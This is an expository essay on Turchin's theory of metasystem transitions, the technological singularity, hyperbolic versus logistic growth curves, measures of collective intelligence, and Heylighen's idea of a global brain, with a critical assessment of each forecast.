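# Metasystem transitions and the singularity as forecasts of a jump in collective intelligence

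## The forecast and the ideas it rests on

A metasystem transition occurs when several existing systems come under a new level of control and so form a new system. "Control" is meant here as in cybernetics, the study of goal-directed systems, where one system controls another by restricting or steering what it does in order to reach a goal. The physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin introduced the term "metasystem transition" around 1970 for the large steps of evolution, such as the step from single cells to many-celled animals. He and later writers also expected computers and networks to bring about another such step, with people among the components of the new system. A second idea, the technological singularity, developed separately. In its best-known version, machines more intelligent than people will appear, and nobody can foresee what follows.

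Both ideas lead to much the same forecast, that accelerating information technology will produce, within decades, an intelligence that differs in kind from today's. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected the technical means to exist within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: a computer that is "awake", a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so close that its users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the cybernetician Francis Heylighen extrapolated a growth curve to a singularity around 2040. He interpreted it as a metasystem transition to a "global brain", the network of people, computers and communication links, which he treats as one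 problem-solving system. Vinge's list includes a route similar to Heylighen's, so the two camps differ mostly over which system will have the new intelligence.

Turchin (1931–2010) worked out his theory in the Soviet Union. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin*, he began in neutron and solid-state physics and moved in the 1960s to the Moscow Institute of Applied Mathematics, where he wrote Refal, an early programming language for AI. In 1968 he wrote *The Inertia of Fear*, a critique of totalitarianism, and he lost his laboratory after it circulated underground. *The Phenomenon of Science*, his cybernetic account of evolution, followed in 1970. By 1973 he had founded the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. He lost his post in 1974, and in 1977 the Soviet authorities expelled him and his family. He settled in New York, where the systems theorist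 Cliff Joslyn suggested to him that hypertext and electronic mail could carry a philosophy with many authors. The two formally founded the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1989, according to *Towards a Theory of Metasystem Transitions*. Heylighen joined in 1990, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project* dates its web server, the first in Belgium, to July 1993. Heylighen's own page, *Francis Heylighen*, describes the Project as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death.

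### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast bundles together four claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- Change is accelerating.
- A new level of organization is forming above individual people and machines.
- That level will be far more intelligent than anything below it.
- It will arrive by a date that someone can name now.

Acceleration doesn't guarantee a new level of organization, and Vinge himself described how it could fail to produce one. If the design work behind better hardware grew too complex to automate, the hardware curves would level off and people would own some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought such a period would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress. The mathematician John von Neumann had already talked in the 1950s of accelerating technology approaching a singularity, but Vinge suspected that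 von Neumann meant only ordinary progress, without superhuman intellect.

A new level of organization need not be intelligent. A cartel is a level of control above its member firms because it controls what they charge, but it may be no better at solving problems than its cleverest member. Connecting many problem-solvers doesn't make the whole intelligent either. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studied a social platform with over two million AI agents and found that the agents together did worse on hard reasoning tasks than single leading models did alone. This is evidence against the idea that size and connection are enough, but the platform has very little control of any kind, so the study doesn't test what a real metasystem would do. Conversely, a single program that improved itself could become far more intelligent than any person without organizing people or machines into a larger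 system.

The date is the least certain part of the forecast. Heylighen collected estimates that different authors had drawn from different trends: 2005 to 2030, 2026, 2045, and 2052 give or take ten years. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, he wrote that debating 2029 against 2035 makes little sense, because the date can change with the choice of variable and data range, and some choices give no date at all. Someone can therefore expect a superhuman intelligence and still reject all the proposed dates.

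Doubts also accumulate across the chain. If a reader gives the first claim an illustrative 70 percent chance, and each of the three later claims 70 percent assuming the ones before it hold, the whole forecast has a chance of about 24 percent. A reader can therefore be fairly confident of every step and still think the whole forecast unlikely.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The relevant kind of mathematical singularity is a pole, a point where the value of a formula becomes infinite. When such a formula is fitted to world population or to inventions per year, the pole falls on a calendar date, called the singular date of that fit. The calculation does not involve intelligence. In an example from Principia Cybernetica Web, the curve fitted to world population reached infinity around 2035, even though actual growth was already slowing.

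Vinge's singularity is a limit to prediction. He argued that people forecast the future with models built on their own experience of intelligence, and that these models must be discarded once greater-than-human intelligence drives events.

The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent systems design more intelligent ones, each step faster than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good described the core idea in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines.

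An intelligence explosion need not have a singular date. Assume each generation of machines is twice as capable as the one before. If the first takes 10 years to design and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into 20 years, so capability grows without limit as that date approaches (a pole). If the design times are instead 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, each step is still faster than the last, but the total time grows without limit and capability stays finite on every date. Whether there is a pole depends on how quickly the design times shorten, and hardly anyone has data on that.

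Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), divided the discussion slightly differently, into three schools: accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion. The first, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects technology to follow smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which never become infinite at a finite date. His main point was that the modest versions of the three schools support each other but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to the year 2099 is making predictions about a period that the event-horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that smarter designers wouldn't speed up the curve.

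The strong form of the limit to prediction probably goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates the limit with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only a player at its level could predict. But a bad player can still predict that Deep Blue will beat him.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

In exponential growth, each existing item produces a fixed number of new ones per year, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant.

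Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. For example, a quantity N that starts at 1 and reaches its singular date 80 years later follows the formula N = 80 / (80 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. N reaches 2 after 40 years, 4 after 60, 8 after 70 and 16 after 75, so the doublings take 40, 20, 10 and 5 years. The percentage growth rate is proportional to N, rising from 1.25 percent a year at the start to 20 percent a year when N is 16. With one day to go, N is about 29,000, and at year 80 the formula divides by zero. Plotting 1/N is a handy check for hyperbolic growth because 1/N falls in a straight line, here from 1 to 0 over the 80 years.

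Logistic growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-curve. The table compares all three curves from the same starting value. The exponential doubles every 40 years, and the logistic curve has the same underlying growth rate and a ceiling of 100.

| Years since start | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
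| 60 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| 70 | 8 | 3.36 | 3.29 |
| 75 | 16 | 3.67 | 3.57 |
| 80 | infinite | 4 | 3.88 |

No real quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before its singular date. The formula doesn't show how it will break. Growth may slow down, stop, or continue under new rules, and a metasystem transition is only one possibility. For example, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports a very close hyperbolic fit with a singular date around 2027, but finds no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around that date.

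A rise that looks sudden is also weak evidence for hyperbolic growth, because exponential growth can look sudden. *Microbial Primer* describes filling an empty Olympic swimming pool with drops of water, starting with one drop and doubling the number every ten seconds. The pool is about 1.5 percent full after five minutes and overflows at six.

The last two columns of the table show a harder problem. The ceiling has so little effect on early growth that it is almost impossible to estimate from early data. After 80 years and two doublings, the exponential and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 differ by 3 percent, which is less than the error in most historical data. With a ceiling of 1,000, the gap is 0.3 percent. By year 400, however, the exponential reaches 1,024, the curve with the higher ceiling about 506, and the curve with the lower ceiling about 91.

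*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted a logistic model to data from the early and middle stages of growth. It recovered the growth rate and the starting value, but the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives a reason why a better fitting method may not help. The first people to take up a new technology are enthusiasts, but the ceiling depends on the reluctant majority. If the two groups behave differently, data on the enthusiasts contain no information about the ceiling, and a fitted curve that supplies one anyway gives "spurious certainty". Fitting programs also tend to flatten an S-curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, according to *Forecasting* (2020), so a forecast of a nearby plateau can be partly a product of the software.

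AI provides a current example. METR, a research organization, measures the length of tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, and extrapolates the results with an exponential. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data, found that it matched the points better, and forecast a plateau in the near future. But the paper scored each curve on the points used to fit it, which is weak evidence for which curve is right where the two diverge. The measurements have kept rising, from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) to 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026). METR warned that its tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours. The forecast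 plateau has not appeared so far, though one could still come later.

### What counts as collective intelligence

The claim that a new level will be "far more intelligent" needs a measure of group intelligence. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, but writers use the term loosely. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes what collaborating groups achieve from the wisdom of crowds, a one-off judgment pooled from many people, but then uses only the term "collective intelligence" for simplicity. It also describes a "c-factor", a single number that predicts how well a group will do across many kinds of task, much as general intelligence does for a person. The c-factor compares groups only with other groups, so a team could have the highest c-factor of all those compared and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

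The strict test requires the group's result to beat that of its best member. Li and colleagues write this as g > max fᵢ, where fᵢ is what member i achieves alone and g is what the group achieves by interacting, both on the same scale. *Collective intelligence in teams* uses the term "strong synergy" for meeting this standard and "weak synergy" for doing better than the average member. If five people score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 alone, a joint score of 85 beats their average of 70 but fails the strict test because the best member scored 90.

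Many real groups do not outperform their best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* notes that groups often have trouble matching even their average member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of AI agents matched or beat their average member but fell short of their best one. But *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which pairs of people outperformed the better of the two.

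A group can beat its best member without any interaction, so passing this test isn't enough to show a new level of organization. If four people separately guess the weight of a 100-kilogram crate as 80, 90, 115 and 119 kilograms, the best guess is off by 10 kilograms, but the average is off by only 1. To show that interaction helped, an experimenter also has to compare the group with an equal number of people who work separately and pool their answers. Groups sometimes lose that comparison too. In the memory experiments that *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* cites, people who recalled items together came up with fewer different ones than the same number of people working apart.

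## Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) explained that he first used the idea of a metasystem transition to analyse how the symbols and languages of science developed. He then found that it gave a single picture of evolution, from the first living cells to scientific theories and industry. A Soviet publisher had accepted the book, but publication stopped after Turchin fell into political trouble, and it first appeared in New York in English translation.

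### The definition

Turchin and Joslyn give the definition in Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*. It has four steps:

1. Take a system S of any kind.
2. Make some number of copies of it, possibly with variations.
3. Unite the copies in a new system S', so that they become its subsystems.
4. Add a mechanism that controls how the S-subsystems behave and how S' produces them.

S' is then a metasystem with respect to S, and the creation of S' is the metasystem transition. The scope of the transition is the original system S, and its scale is the number of systems that S' unites. For example, when 10,000 conscripts form an army, the scope is one conscript (not the society he comes from) and the scale is 10,000. The smallest possible scale is one, which occurs when a new mechanism takes control of a single system that has not been copied.

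A metasystem differs from a mere collection of systems because it has a mechanism that controls them. Ten thousand people who happen to be in the same street are not an army, because nothing controls what they do together. The mechanism must also control how many S-subsystems are produced and of what kinds, and Turchin's law of growth depends on this second form of control.

One can also describe a transition by what the system does. Let A be the activity at the top level of control. The transition adds a level above it, and the activity of that level, A', consists in controlling A:

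control of A = A'

The level that carries out A is now the penultimate level. The formula lets people identify a transition without knowing the system's internal structure, but the result depends heavily on how they describe the activities. Biologists mostly use narrower criteria, and it remains an objection to Turchin's definition that it is too broad.

In a review of Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science*, Joslyn (1986) tried to express the transition in set theory. His version sorts at least four subsystems into at least two groups, with every subsystem in exactly one group and fewer groups than subsystems. This captures the hierarchy but leaves out control, so sorting six coins into two piles would qualify. It also rules out transitions of scale one.

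### Cells and computers

Many-celled organisms are the classic example. S is a cell that can survive on its own, and S' is an organism of thousands or millions of cells. At first the control mechanism only holds the cells together, and no separate part of the organism is responsible for control. Later the cells specialize and form tissues, the tissues form organs, and hormones and nerves coordinate the whole. The control system often consists of modified units. Turchin (1991), in *Integration and differentiation*, pointed out that nerve cells are basically the same kind of thing as single-celled organisms, just as officers are soldiers with special training.

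Units lose abilities when they specialize. Turchin's *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, the third chapter of the book, describes how cells that join an organism lose functions they would need to live independently, because other cells perform them.

Turchin also wrote in that chapter that the joining of cells concerns only structure and has no functional formula, since single cells already respond to stimuli. His list of functional transitions therefore omits the joining of cells, though he and Joslyn later called it a classic case. The term "metasystem transition" thus covers changes in what a system consists of and changes in what it can do, and either can happen without the other. A world state, for instance, could unite billions of people under a new level of control without doing anything beyond what existing states already do.

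The stored-program computer is a purely functional example. In a mechanical calculator, the top level of activity is performing the four arithmetic operations. Von Neumann proposed storing programs in the machine and treating them as data. His computer still does arithmetic, but a program controls which operation comes next, which adds a second level. Fortran, the first programming language independent of any particular machine, added a third level, a translator that turns the user's code into the program the computer runs. Neither step requires copying the arithmetic unit, so these look like transitions of scale one.

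Turchin and Joslyn don't include the human user when they count levels of control, because the user is always at the top. For the forecast, this means that a new level of control inside a machine is not a level above people as long as people still decide what the machine is for.

### The ladder from movement to culture

Turchin described the evolution of behaviour as six transitions, each with its own formula. According to chapter 4 of his book *The Phenomenon of Science*, in each one something that was fixed by external conditions becomes variable, and trial and error can then change it.

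| Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| control of position = movement | The parts of a cell have random positions | Membranes and tiny hairs or tails connect the parts and move them |
| control of movement = irritability | Movement has no connection with the surroundings | An outside stimulus sets off movement |
| control of irritability = complex reflex | A stimulus acts on the muscles directly | A nerve net lies in between, and the response also depends on a goal |
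| control of reflexes = associating | Inherited responses stay the same for life | Experience creates and removes connections |
| control of associating = thinking | An animal connects only what it has met together | A person can connect any two things |
| control of thinking = culture | Each brain has only its own models of the world | Language gives a society common models, which people improve and pass on |

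Turchin used "goal" in a nerve net to mean only the state of certain internal neurons. A hungry animal approaches food and a fed one may not, although the food looks the same to both. Pavlov's dogs are an example of associating. If a whistle always accompanies food, the whistle alone eventually makes the dog salivate.

Turchin illustrated the step to thinking with a dog, a bench and a fence. The dog knows it can drag the bench, and if the bench is already at the fence, it will climb up and jump over. But unless someone teaches it, the dog won't drag the bench to the fence, because it can't imagine the combination as a goal. In Turchin's abstract version, situation A can lead directly to B, C or D, D to G, H, I or J, and I to B, C or Z. No single known step leads from A to Z, so an animal that wants Z either does nothing or tries steps at random. A person tries the steps in imagination, discards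 the useless ones and finds A → D → I → Z, adding connections that experience never supplied.

Language is the important part for culture, and Turchin thought that using it to build models matters as much as using it to communicate. In his example, a scout watches a cave and bends one finger for each enemy who goes in and unbends one for each who comes out. The bent fingers always show how many are inside, which the scout could not keep in his head if there were twenty. Language in this sense extends the brain, and because people share it, it extends all their brains at once.

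Turchin called his account of thinking a hypothesis, and the next step, to culture, is even less secure. Joslyn objected that a new level of control should appear later than the level it controls, whereas mind and culture undoubtedly arose together, and other primates may also have a rudimentary culture. If he is right, culture doesn't fit the pattern, even though any forecast of a further level has to start from it.

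In Turchin's theory, a new level of control produces more intelligence only if it connects the units at their own highest level. An anthill is a metasystem with respect to the ant, and some ants can't live outside it. But Turchin called it a blind alley because ants interact only in their lowest functions and their brains have almost nothing to exchange.

### Why transitions can speed up

Natural selection needs many generations to build a new level. Turchin argued that people are far faster because they do the trial and error in their heads. The fifth chapter, *From Step to Step*, adds the "stairway effect". A small child at the foot of a giant staircase can't go up until it can climb one step, but then it can climb the rest. Similarly, someone who has made tool B to work on material A can make tool C to produce better Bs, and then tool D to produce better Cs, without learning anything new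 in principle.

Turchin found metasystem transitions throughout the history of technology. Farmers took control of plants and animals that people had only gathered and hunted. In the first industrial revolution, engines took over the movement of machines. In the second, which he dated from the 1950s, automatic systems began to control the engines.

This offers a reason for acceleration, which a growth curve alone does not. But Turchin also assumed that any qualitative change comes from a metasystem transition at some level of a system. Someone who accepts that assumption will look for a transition behind every important change and probably find one, so a long list of examples is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

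### Like units and unlike units

The definition involves copies of S, so it fits cases in which similar units join. Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, called these transitions homogeneous and added heterogeneous ones, in which different, previously independent components join by symbiosis. The standard biological example is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's energy. It descends from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell. According to Sharov, both kinds of transition succeed only if cooperation between the components is evolutionarily stable, which means roughly that components don't gain an advantage and spread when they stop cooperating.

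A union of people and computers would be heterogeneous, so forecasters can't simply apply to it the conclusions Turchin drew from cells or conscripts.

### The law of branching growth

The "law of the branching growth of the penultimate level" is the part of Turchin's theory that bears most directly on growth. A new control mechanism forms while the units it controls are still few. The units then multiply enormously and become more varied, while the mechanism develops further.

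Turchin and his colleagues give a reason for each stage. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* explains that the system has to start with few units because trial and error can search only a limited number of combinations. If each unit can be in ten states, three units have 1,000 possible arrangements, but ten units have ten billion. Once a workable arrangement exists, adding units becomes useful because something can now coordinate them. A greater variety of units makes better control more valuable. Growth in the units and improvements in control reinforce each other until the system approaches a new equilibrium, and then growth slows.

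The examples range in scale from molecules to animals. Once sequences of nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA) came to specify proteins, molecules with many thousands of nucleotides followed. Once cells could cooperate, organisms grew to the size of today's animals. Turchin explained the large human cerebral cortex in the same way. He argued that because the cortex stores associations, it expanded once the brain could control how they form.

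Joslyn found that Turchin offered little explanation for the law. Joslyn guessed that extra units stop being a disadvantage after the transition, which allows exponential growth. The verbal statement of the law isn't precise enough to determine the shape of the curve. Let n be the number of units and c the capacity of the control mechanism. If n grows at a speed proportional to c, and c at a speed proportional to n, both end up growing exponentially. If the percentage growth rate of n is proportional to c, and c stays proportional to n, growth is hyperbolic and n would become infinite at a finite date. In both versions n and c reinforce each other, but neither version includes the slowdown, which needs a limit that the law doesn't specify.

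Under the law, rapid growth in the number of units is a temporary phase between two equilibria. Forecasts that date a singularity by extending the steepest part of the curve therefore leave out the slowdown that follows.

Turchin stated that the new control structure "precedes and causes" the rapid multiplication of units. A sudden increase in their number may therefore indicate that the control above them is already in place, rather than about to emerge.

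In Principia Cybernetica's *The Future of Humanity*, Heylighen and Joslyn wrote that "the level of thinking is presently exploding" and took this as a likely sign that a "metarational" level, the global brain, is emerging. But on Turchin's ladder the level above thinking is culture, which already exists, so the explosion could be the branching growth that Turchin's law predicts for the level below culture. The history of science fits this reading fairly well. The first scientific journals appeared in the second half of the seventeenth century, and the mass of articles came afterwards.

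Heylighen and Joslyn can reply that control and units develop together, so a new control mechanism could be growing unnoticed during the explosion. That is possible, and the law allows a further level. But we can't tell from the explosion alone whether a level is forming now or formed long ago. To support their reading, they would have to name a new mechanism that steers human thought on a large scale.

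### Science as society's brain

The last chapter of Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* applies the theory to his own time. He argued that culture had produced critical thinking and that critical thinking had produced science, which he considered the highest known level of control. He described humanity as a "super-being" and science as its "super-brain", because scientific models could never have arisen in the minds of individuals outside a culture. This claim resembles the strict test of collective intelligence, in which a group must outperform its best member, although Turchin did not measure this.

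His figures came from the Soviet scholar G. N. Dobrov and the historian of science Derek Price:

- The number of scientific articles doubled every 12 to 15 years.
- The number of people working in science doubled every 15 years in Western Europe, every 10 in the United States and every 7 in the Soviet Union.
- About 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time.
- The growth rates of population, production and science were roughly in the ratio 1:2:4.

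Turchin put population growth at about 2 percent a year. The ratio implies growth of about 4 percent for production and 8 percent for science, so population, production and science would double in about 35, 18 and 9 years respectively. He called the ratio healthy because in an evolving animal the muscles grow faster than the body as a whole and the brain grows faster than the muscles. This analogy is not a reason to expect the ratio to last.

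Turchin didn't expect science to keep growing this fast indefinitely. Between 0.5 and 1 percent of people in the most developed countries worked in science, and he thought this share would eventually level off, probably at no more than 25 percent. He didn't calculate when, but his growth rates imply a rough latest date. If science grows by 8 percent a year and population by 2 percent, the share of scientists doubles about every 12 years, so it would reach 25 percent in about 56 years from 1 percent, or about 68 years from 0.5 percent. Counting from 1970, growth at those rates would have to end by 2026 to 2038 at the latest.

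Turchin expected the volume of information to cause trouble long before that. Of about 50,000 scientific periodicals founded by the early 1960s, some 30,000 were still appearing in 1966. They had published 6 million articles, and the total was growing by 500,000 a year. (At that rate, about 8 percent a year, the total would double in roughly nine years, rather than the 12 to 15 he gives elsewhere.) Even in narrow specialties, scientists had to choose between reading articles and doing their work. American estimates suggested that 10 to 20 percent of research and development was unnecessary because someone had already done similar work, at a cost of $1.25 billion. In the design of coal-cutting machines, Soviet examiners rejected 40 percent of applications for invention certificates as repetitions in 1946 and 85 percent in 1961.

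Turchin thought it too early to speak of a crisis, but he expected one "in the near future" unless the organization of research changed fundamentally. His remedy was another metasystem transition, the "scientific control of the system of science". One part was metascience, which would supply principles for choosing among research plans, or "plans for plans". He feared that without such principles, prestige and personal contacts would decide what people investigated. The other part was the study of science as a social institution. Because science, production and politics had grown together, he concluded that controlling science meant scientific control of society as a whole.

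In this plan, machines would take over routine work, including sorting and retrieving information, and later design experiments by themselves. People would move on to whatever work was still creative, and the boundary between routine and creative work would keep rising. In Turchin's view, creativity is itself a metasystem transition, because it always goes beyond the existing system of control.

Turchin also wrote that machines could not handle scientific information satisfactorily until people had completely formalized the language of science, so that a machine could process every statement. This has turned out to be largely wrong. Search engines find, and language models summarize, huge numbers of papers written in ordinary prose. These tools may or may not have made research more productive, but they did not need the complete formalization that Turchin thought his remedy required.

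Turchin said that science cannot determine society's goals. People can use it to predict the results of their actions, but choosing an ultimate goal takes an act of will. His own goal was to make a lasting, constructive contribution to evolution, which he offered as a substitute for the immortality that religions promise.

### Integration and freedom

Turchin was a dissident as well as a cybernetician, and he saw how easily a theory of ever higher control could serve a dictatorship. He argued that creativity comes from individuals, so a totalitarian state that suppresses them destroys the source of its own development. He also rejected pure individualism, because further development requires people to integrate. He proposed a society that integrates people while preserving their freedom, and he used an analogy with cells to argue that this was possible. Cells in an organism still exchange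 matter with their surroundings and divide, and these activities keep the organism alive. He thought free creative acts would likewise remain the basis of an integrated society.

The analogy is weak, and Turchin's own account of specialization shows why. Cells lose many abilities when they join an organism. Most nerve cells in an adult no longer divide, and cells that divide outside the body's control cause cancer. Sharov also wrote that control always changes the components to improve the performance of the whole. If people joined a metasystem as cells did, they would probably lose much of their freedom. Turchin may still be right that integrated people could remain free, but the history of cells doesn't support that claim.

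Turchin had "no doubt" that people would one day exchange information directly between their nervous systems, "perhaps not too far in the future". He thought a higher system of control over the joined network would have to follow. Individuals might experience this system as something alien or merge into a new common consciousness, and he considered merging more probable and more attractive. But he also saw ways that integration could fail. People might settle into a perfectly stable and contented society that no longer develops, or human beings might be unsuitable material for further integration, as arthropods seem to be. He advised preserving as many variants as possible and never irreversibly closing off an alternative.

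In October 1989, Turchin and Joslyn turned these ideas into a programme in Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*. The journal *Kybernetes* published it the following year, beginning with Turchin and Joslyn (1990), *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)*. They predicted that integration would continue in two dimensions. In width, existing cultures would grow into a world society with a world government, and the biosphere would come under human control. In depth, individual people would join physically into "human super-beings" by connecting their nervous systems. Members would become immortal in a cybernetic sense, because Turchin and Joslyn saw a person as an organization of matter that could survive a change of material.

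Turchin and Joslyn expected only a small part of humanity to integrate. They argued that evolution builds pyramids, in which simple organisms remain numerous below the complex ones, and that the will to immortality varies from person to person. Everyone else would live on as "human plankton". They insisted that integration could only be voluntary, but they also predicted that the integrated minority would end up controlling the universe and nobody else would be able to compete. If both claims are true, people could freely refuse to join, but only by giving up any say in the long-term future.

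Principia Cybernetica Web records that the strong tone was meant to provoke a reaction and started a sometimes heated debate on a cybernetics mailing list. In a 1993 restatement, Principia Cybernetica's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen described the future beings as hybrids of people and machines in which the border between brain and computer no longer matters. They left open whether the result would be one being or a society of beings. This is a large gap for a theory of control, since the answer determines whether there is a new level of control.

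### Dates and tests

The Manifesto gives no dates for its predictions, and the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science* gives only vague times, such as "near future". Some of the predictions could still turn out to be false.

| Prediction | Time given | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| The share of people in science levels off, probably at 25 percent or less | None | A share well above 25 percent |
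| An information crisis comes unless people reorganize research | "Near future" | Decades of growth with neither a crisis nor a reorganization |
| Machines need a completely formalized scientific language | None | Machines that handle ordinary scientific text well |
| World society and world government | None | No observation at any particular time |
| Direct links between nervous systems lead to super-beings | "Perhaps not too far in the future" for the links | Only proof that it is impossible |
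| A small part of humanity integrates | None | Most people integrating |

The information crisis would be a good test if Turchin had said what counts as a crisis. He gave some measurable symptoms, such as the share of duplicated research, but no threshold. His predictions of a world government and of super-beings could be confirmed but never refuted, because he set no deadline, so the absence of both so far is only slight evidence against them.

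The branching-growth law is easier to test because it also applies to the past. It would be false if units had often multiplied on a large scale before any control over them existed. But merely holding cells together counts as control, so a defender of the law can find an early control mechanism in almost any history. For a fair test, the defender would have to name the mechanism and date its appearance before looking at the growth figures.

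## The view that people and their networks are becoming a global brain

Turchin expected people to form a higher system by linking their nervous systems. Heylighen's version of the forecast does not require such a link. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, he argued that competition makes technology more efficient, and that efficient technology brings more people into contact and so into conflict. The rules and shared media that settle these conflicts then grow into the control system of a new whole, without anyone having to plan it.

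### From less friction to more coordination

Heylighen sees evolution as a form of learning. Trial and error produces variants and eliminates the ones that fail. The mathematician Claude Shannon defined information as a reduction in uncertainty, so eliminating variants creates information by definition, and the survivors carry knowledge of what works. Heylighen concludes that evolution has a direction, towards better adapted and more cooperative systems, despite errors and setbacks.

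Technology is moving towards doing more with less, which Heylighen calls "ephemeralization", after the inventor Buckminster Fuller. Competitors who get more output from the same input tend to win, and the rest must copy them or disappear. This applies to religions seeking converts as well as to carmakers. The process reinforces itself because efficiency frees time and money for research. Heylighen's examples include the real price of food, which fell by 75 percent in half a century, and the time needed to travel around the world. The trip took Magellan's ships more than two years, a plane in 1945 two weeks, and a supersonic plane less than a day.

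The travel example also shows a limit. Concorde, the last supersonic airliner in service, stopped flying in 2003, so passengers' top speed had already fallen when Heylighen wrote. He accepts that savings of matter and energy have a limit, since feeding, moving and building always require a minimum of both. But he sees no clear limit to improvements in how people exchange information and work together, and his forecast depends on these improvements.

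He describes all such losses as friction, which makes effects weaker than their causes. Friction matters most in long chains. If every link passes on half of what it receives, only 0.1 percent is left after ten links, but if every link passes on 99 percent, 90 percent is left. A story retold by neighbours loses its details within a few steps, while a forwarded e-mail arrives intact however many people forward it.

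With less friction, people's actions affect more strangers, and more strangers get in each other's way, which Heylighen calls social friction. For example, two cars that meet at a narrow crossing can block each other unless there is a simple priority rule. Heylighen calls any agreed system of rules with some means of enforcing them an "institution", and he argues that selection favours institutions because conflict wastes resources.

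Getting from needing an institution to having one is difficult because everyone may want a rule while nobody wants the burden of obeying or enforcing it. Heylighen explains this step with the "medium", the part of the environment that several agents share. Agents compete with each other, but they usually don't compete with the medium because it needs different resources, so agents and medium can easily evolve to benefit each other. For example, an animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, others follow, and a path forms. Once the path is well worn, it mostly determines where the animals walk. The medium has then become what Heylighen calls a "mediator", which coordinates the agents that use it.

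This works for grass, but a website usually has an owner, and the owner may compete with the users. A search company that sells advertising wants its users' attention and money, which they could use for something else. Heylighen adds that relations that harm the agents or the medium can't last. That is true, but such relations can end in collapse. Overfishing ends when the fish are gone, even if no institution has appeared to limit it.

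### Stigmergy in search engines and Wikipedia

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Biologists first observed it in social insects such as termites. Heylighen distinguishes quantitative stigmergy, which ranks options that already exist, from qualitative stigmergy, which creates new ones.

Ant trails are the standard case of quantitative stigmergy. An ant that finds food leaves a scent on its path, which attracts other ants, and they strengthen the scent if they also find food. Google's PageRank does something similar with links. In simplified form, every page divides its importance equally among the pages it links to, so a page with an importance of 12 and three outgoing links gives 4 to each. A page with only one of those links therefore outranks a page with links from three obscure sites that give it 1 each. People who create links aren't trying to rank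 pages, but their links help strangers find good ones.

The strength of an ant trail is a fairly good guide to food because ants mark the paths that led them to it. Links are a less reliable guide to good web pages. People often link to a page because it is already well known, which makes it even better known, and some create links only to raise their own pages in search rankings.

Heylighen gives Wikipedia as his example of qualitative stigmergy. One person writes a paragraph, and a stranger notices a gap in it and fills it. They never need to communicate, because the text shows what remains to be done. Heylighen describes this as variation and selection, in which later editors keep good passages and remove poor ones. The site stores all earlier versions, so anyone can undo a harmful deletion.

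According to Heylighen, a global brain requires no hierarchical control. Wikipedia, however, has written policies and administrators who can delete pages and block users. This partly supports his theory, since institutions did develop around a shared medium. But editors argued over the rules and adopted them deliberately, so Wikipedia is weak evidence that institutions arise without anyone intending them.

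Heylighen also wrote that Google and Wikipedia give users an intelligence well beyond that of any individual. Wikipedia covers more than any one person knows, but so does a printed encyclopedia whose contributors each write one article alone. Breadth of coverage therefore doesn't show that interaction made the group better at solving problems.

### The comparison with a brain

Heylighen calls the mechanisms on the web and in the brain "virtually identical". In the brain, connections that neurons use successfully become stronger and the others weaken. In 1996 he and his student Johan Bollen proposed that the web should learn in the same way, by adding a direct link from page A to page C if many readers went from A through B to C. Nobody had applied the method to the whole web by 2007, but Heylighen thought people did roughly the same thing by hand when they found a page by a long route and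 then linked to it directly.

Heylighen compares qualitative stigmergy to conscious thought. On the view he adopts, the brain consists of many specialized modules with few direct connections. People who talk to themselves or sketch a diagram put one module's result into the outside world, where their senses pick it up and other modules can work on it. Children later learn to do this silently. In global workspace theory, which Heylighen takes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, consciousness is the inner space where the modules share such results. Heylighen sees the web as a similar workspace for people.

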